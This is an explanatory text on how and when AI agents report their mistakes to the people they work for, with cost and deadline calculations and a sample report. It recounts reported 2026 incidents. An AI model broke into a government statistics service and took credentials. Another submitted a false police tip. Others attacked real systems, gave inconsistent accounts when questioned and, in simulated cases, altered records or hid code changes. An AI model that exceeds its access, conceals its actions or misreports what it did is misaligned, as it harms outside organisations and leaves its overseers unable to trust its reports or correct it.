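In the earlier example of the duplicate-checking agent, 28 per cent of suspicious payments were real mistakes. Suppose a false alarm takes 15 minutes of the bookkeeper's time, which costs $10 at $40 an hour. The expected cost of a false alarm, on the right-hand side, is then 72 per cent of $10, or $7.20. If the investigation would take so long that the payment could no longer be cancelled for free, only recalled for $200, the expected cost of waiting, on the left-hand side, is 28 per cent of $200, or $56, and the agent should report at once. The two sides are equal when waiting adds about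 $26 to the cost of a real mistake.

Over 1,000 payments, that agent would report 19 real duplicates and raise 49 false alarms. The false alarms would cost $490 in the bookkeeper's time, and the real reports would save $3,800 if each one avoided a recall.

The larger danger is that the bookkeeper stops reading the reports. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitors that halt an agent or call in a person, but warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people who receive the alerts. If false alarms led her to skip half of all reports, the company would lose $1,900 of its savings, almost four times the cost of her reading time.

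The agent can limit this by sorting suspected mistakes by deadline. It can interrupt her about a payment that goes out in an hour and put less urgent mistakes in a daily list.

### How often agents correct their own errors

Many errors need no report because the agent soon corrects them. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in its dataset, ReInBench, which contains 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors in each run, and three researchers checked the results. The agents corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors without help.

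| | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Share that the agent corrected | 55% | 33% |
| Median number of steps to correct an error | 2 | 3 |
| Longest correction | 78 steps | 48 steps |

On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 46 per cent of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66 per cent. GPT-5, from 2025, did all the Web tasks. Agents in late 2026 may well do better.

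The medians include only errors that the agent did correct. On desktop tasks, agents corrected roughly 27 per cent of all errors within two steps, and later corrected at most about 38 per cent of the rest. On Web tasks, they corrected at most about 20 per cent of the errors that remained after three steps. An agent that has tried for two or three steps without success therefore probably needs help, and should usually report the error by then.

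However, some steps take much longer than others. Two clicks take seconds, but two steps that involve a question to the bank can take a day. Duan and colleagues counted steps, not hours, so we can't tell from their figures whether the agents would have met a deadline. An agent should use the step count to judge whether it is likely to succeed, but it should check a clock to see whether it has time to keep trying.

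Most payments also differ from the errors in the dataset. In one example, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later. It could fix the error without anyone else's agreement. Duan and colleagues also count an error as corrected if the agent finds another valid way to continue its task. By that standard, a mistaken booking could count as corrected if the agent made the right one and left the wrong one in place.

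Correcting only some of the errors in a run did not help much. Agents completed 60 per cent of the tasks in which they corrected every error, 18 per cent of those in which they corrected some, and 21 per cent of those in which they corrected none. An agent that has fixed one problem has little reason to assume that the rest of its work is correct.

The researchers also built a program, ReCoF, that uses an agent's last few steps to predict whether it will correct an error on its own. Depending on the model, ReCoF caught between 59 and 75 per cent of the errors that the agent never corrected, and about three in ten of its warnings were needless. The researchers did not test what happens when someone acts on a warning, and Xiao and colleagues found that a needless interruption can make an agent fail.

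Reporting a mistake doesn't have to interrupt the repair, though. The agent can tell the bookkeeper what happened and what it is trying, then keep working while she reads the message. If the repair works, the report has taken only a minute of her time.

### The latest useful report time

A report helps only if the principal has time to read it, decide what to do and carry out the recovery before the window closes. If the window lasts W hours, the principal takes a hours to respond and the handling time is r hours, the latest useful report time is:

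W − a − r hours after the action

With a 24-hour window, a nine-hour response time and one hour of handling, the agent has 24 − 9 − 1 = 14 hours to report a mistake. If it pays at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, it has to send the report by 4 a.m. on Wednesday. The bookkeeper responds by 1 p.m., and the recovery finishes at 2 p.m., just as the window closes. If the agent doesn't notice the mistake until 5 a.m., a report alone is too late, even though the window has nine hours left.

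The formula treats the response time as fixed, and people aren't that regular. Suppose nine hours is only the average and response times follow an exponential distribution, as detection delays did in the earlier calculation. The recovery has to start by hour 23, and the chance that the response comes too late is then:

| When the agent reports | Chance that the response comes too late |
|---|---|
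| Immediately | 8% |
| 2 hours after the action | 10% |
| 6 hours after | 15% |
| 14 hours after | 37% |
| 20 hours after | 72% |

A report at hour 14 therefore fails more than a third of the time. For a 90 per cent chance of a timely response, the agent would have to report within a little over two hours of paying. An agent working out the latest useful time to report should assume a slow response time, such as one that nine out of ten responses beat, rather than the average.

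The time of day can matter more than either. In an office that closes at five, a report at 4.55 p.m. may get an answer in five minutes, while one at 5.05 p.m. may wait 16 hours. The latest useful time to report anything that expires overnight is therefore shortly before closing, whatever the formula gives. For the invoice paid on Friday afternoon, that leaves less than an hour to report the mistake.

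The latest time at which a report is still useful depends on the remedy. In the earlier example with several deadlines, the company had to start a cancellation by hour 2 or a recall by hour 20. If the bookkeeper answers within an hour, the agent has to report by hour 1 for the cancellation and by hour 19 for the recall. If the agent reports at hour 5, it is too late for the free cancellation, but the company can still start the $200 recall.

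A report after hour 19 is still worth sending because the company can negotiate with the supplier and stop the agent from repeating the mistake on the next invoice. Under Regulation E, consumers can also be liable for later losses that a prompt report would have prevented.

### Cancelling first and reporting second

Suppose an agent working in Gmail's own app sends a customer the wrong price and has 30 seconds to cancel the message. Even a person who responds quickly might take five minutes. For the reply to come in time, the agent would have to report the mistake about four and a half minutes before sending the message, which is impossible. The agent should cancel the message and then report that it did.

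Cancelling the message without asking is reasonable here. If the price turns out to be right, the agent can send the message again, and the customer gets it only a few minutes late. If the agent had stopped to ask first, the customer would have read a price that might be wrong.

The same reasoning applies to longer windows when the principal is slow to answer. At ten past four on Friday, the agent can put the $8,000 payment on hold, ask the bookkeeper, and release the money if she confirms that there were two orders. A hold gives her as much time to answer as a cancellation would, and commits the company to less.

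Other hurried steps can do harm. Restoring an old copy of a shared file can erase what other people have written since, and disabling a leaked password can stop every program that still uses it. The agent should act alone to stop a time limit from running out only if someone can easily reverse the step and the agent already has permission to take it. An agent that undid a mistake with a token it happened to find would repeat what PocketOS's agent did.

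An agent should involve the principal before acting if it will have no safe way to pause the deadline for undoing the action and no report could arrive in time. The payments that the company holds over a weekend are an example.

### Two late reports from 2026

In two cases in 2026, AI developers learned what their own agents had done to other organisations' websites and told those organisations months after the event. In both cases, the developer was the agent's principal.

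On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). On a Philadelphia police page, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic told the police about this on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

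Those 81 days include the time Anthropic took both to find the tip and to report it. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the submission of sensitive forms with other cases that had "minimal real-world impact". By luck, the tip was marked as spam, so by October there was probably little to recover. But a false tip is easy to withdraw only until a detective acts on it, and the agent had no way to know when that would happen.

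The Medicare case shows more clearly where the time went. An internal OpenAI model, running without the full safeguards of the company's public products, was assigned to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figure, it broke into a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

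| What happened | Date (Australian time) | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke into the service | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach | 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | At least 29 days |
| The agency's staff saw the email | 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 35.5 hours |
| The agency confirmed the vulnerability | 15 September | 4 days |

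The first delay arose because OpenAI did not detect the breach until it reviewed old runs, a review it began after another incident in July. The 29 days are harder to defend, because OpenAI knew by then what had happened. The company says it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account, and that it now thinks it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company admitted to Australian lawmakers on 6 October that it had botched its handling of the incident.

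By September, nobody could undo the agent's access to the internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records. Services Australia could still close the vulnerability and replace any exposed passwords, as it could have done in June, but the delay had given others more time to find the same way in.

The first report was inaccurate despite the extra month. OpenAI's email of 10 September reported "no evidence" that the model had accessed credentials. The company's public statement of 28 September, much of which appears in Gibson (2026), *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Unless OpenAI corrected this privately, the agency could reasonably have thought for 18 days that its passwords were safe. A short message in August asking the agency to replace them as a precaution would have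 done more good than the fuller one in September.

Reporting quickly also has a drawback, because the first explanation may be wrong. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during security tests. It described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and attributed the behaviour partly to biased reasoning. It said it had made the error by relying on what the models had written about their beliefs, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

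The early report was wrong about why the models acted as they did. That error matters to anyone judging the models, but the owners of the attacked systems could change their passwords without knowing the reason. An early report can avoid this kind of error by describing what happened and leaving the cause open.

OpenAI's 29 days were not unusual for a human organisation. An audit covered in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that Services Australia itself took 50 days or more to report 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator after learning of them. However, a website's owner can fix a breach, which a regulator can rarely do.

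OpenAI also lost time by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day. The response time in the formula starts when the agent or its developer sends the report, so it includes any wait for someone to open it.

### Whether agents disclose their mistakes

The principals in these cases learned of the mistakes by searching records, which is slow. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and missed an incident from January 2026, which it discovered in August. It then screened 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. If the agent had reported its mistake at the time, Anthropic would have known about the incident months earlier.

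There is little evidence on how often agents report their mistakes. The models did not try to conceal what they had done in any of the four incidents Anthropic assessed, but the January incident still went unnoticed for months. A mistake that an agent doesn't hide can still be missed if it appears only in a transcript that nobody reads.

Asking the agent afterwards is not a dependable substitute. When Anthropic's researchers questioned the model Claude Mythos 5 about its attack, its answers were inconsistent. It was more willing to admit possible harm when they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Another model acknowledged its biased reasoning when questioned. To find out what happened, a principal should check the agent's tool-call records as well as its account.

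Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes simulated cases in which agents altered records or hid a code change. The researchers set out to find deliberate concealment like this, so the cases don't show how often an agent keeps quiet about an honest mistake.

Agents also can't report mistakes they haven't noticed. Of the 725 errors that agents corrected in ReInBench, Duan and colleagues found 172 where the agent never visibly recognised the error. They did not measure whether agents told users about their errors. A direct test could let an agent make a duplicate payment, then record whether it tells the user and, if so, after how many minutes.

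Anthropic, in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, asks the model to be honest about what it did and any mistakes it made. OpenAI, in the late 2025 versions of its Model Spec, asks models to report sensitive or costly actions at the end of the task, and also during it where feasible, and to be especially open about mistakes and unintended consequences.

Neither document gives a time limit. Suppose an agent pays an invoice twice in the first hour of a ten-hour job and notices at once, but reports it only in an accurate summary at the end. It has been honest, but the company has lost its chance to cancel the payment. A company that uses agents should therefore add its own rule, for example that the agent must report a suspected mistake before the cheapest remedy expires, or at once if it doesn't know when that is.

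### What a useful report contains

Public descriptions of agents give little guidance on what to tell people after a mistake. *When Agents Act Unwatched* reviewed 63 research papers, manuals and similar documents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring records, two clearly showed a way to recover from a wrong action, and one clearly showed a way for people to challenge an action. Developers may have unpublished procedures, but a company setting up an agent will find few examples to copy.

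A useful report covers the action, the deadline, the options and who can use them. Suppose the company lets only the bookkeeper and her manager cancel payments. At ten past four on Friday, the agent could write:

> We may have paid Harlow Supply twice for the same $8,000 bill. If so, could you or Dana cancel the second payment in the bank queue by 5 p.m. today (Friday, New York time)? There is no charge for cancelling, but I don't have permission to do it. I paid invoice 2026-0417 at 4 p.m., and at 4.10 p.m. I noticed that we had paid their invoice 417 for the same amount on the 3rd. I think it is the same bill, but I have not ruled out that there were two orders. After 5 p.m., the bank can try to reverse the payment, and we can ask Harlow for a refund.

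The report starts with the deadline because the bookkeeper may see only the first line on her phone. The deadline is a clock time with a time zone, since "within 50 minutes" would mislead her if she opened the message later. The report also includes the time when the agent noticed the mistake because some time limits start then, such as the 24 hours for reversing an ACH transfer. It separates what the agent knows from what it suspects so that she can check the one open question, perhaps by calling the supplier.

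If nobody answers, the agent should try someone else while there is still time to act. In this case it could write to Dana at half past four.

Outsiders need a different report. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests that people affected by an agent's action may need to know only what the agent did, on what authority, which organisation is responsible, and how to get the action corrected. The Philadelphia police would have benefited from a message on 18 July identifying the tip, stating that an AI model had made it up, and giving the phone number of someone at Anthropic.
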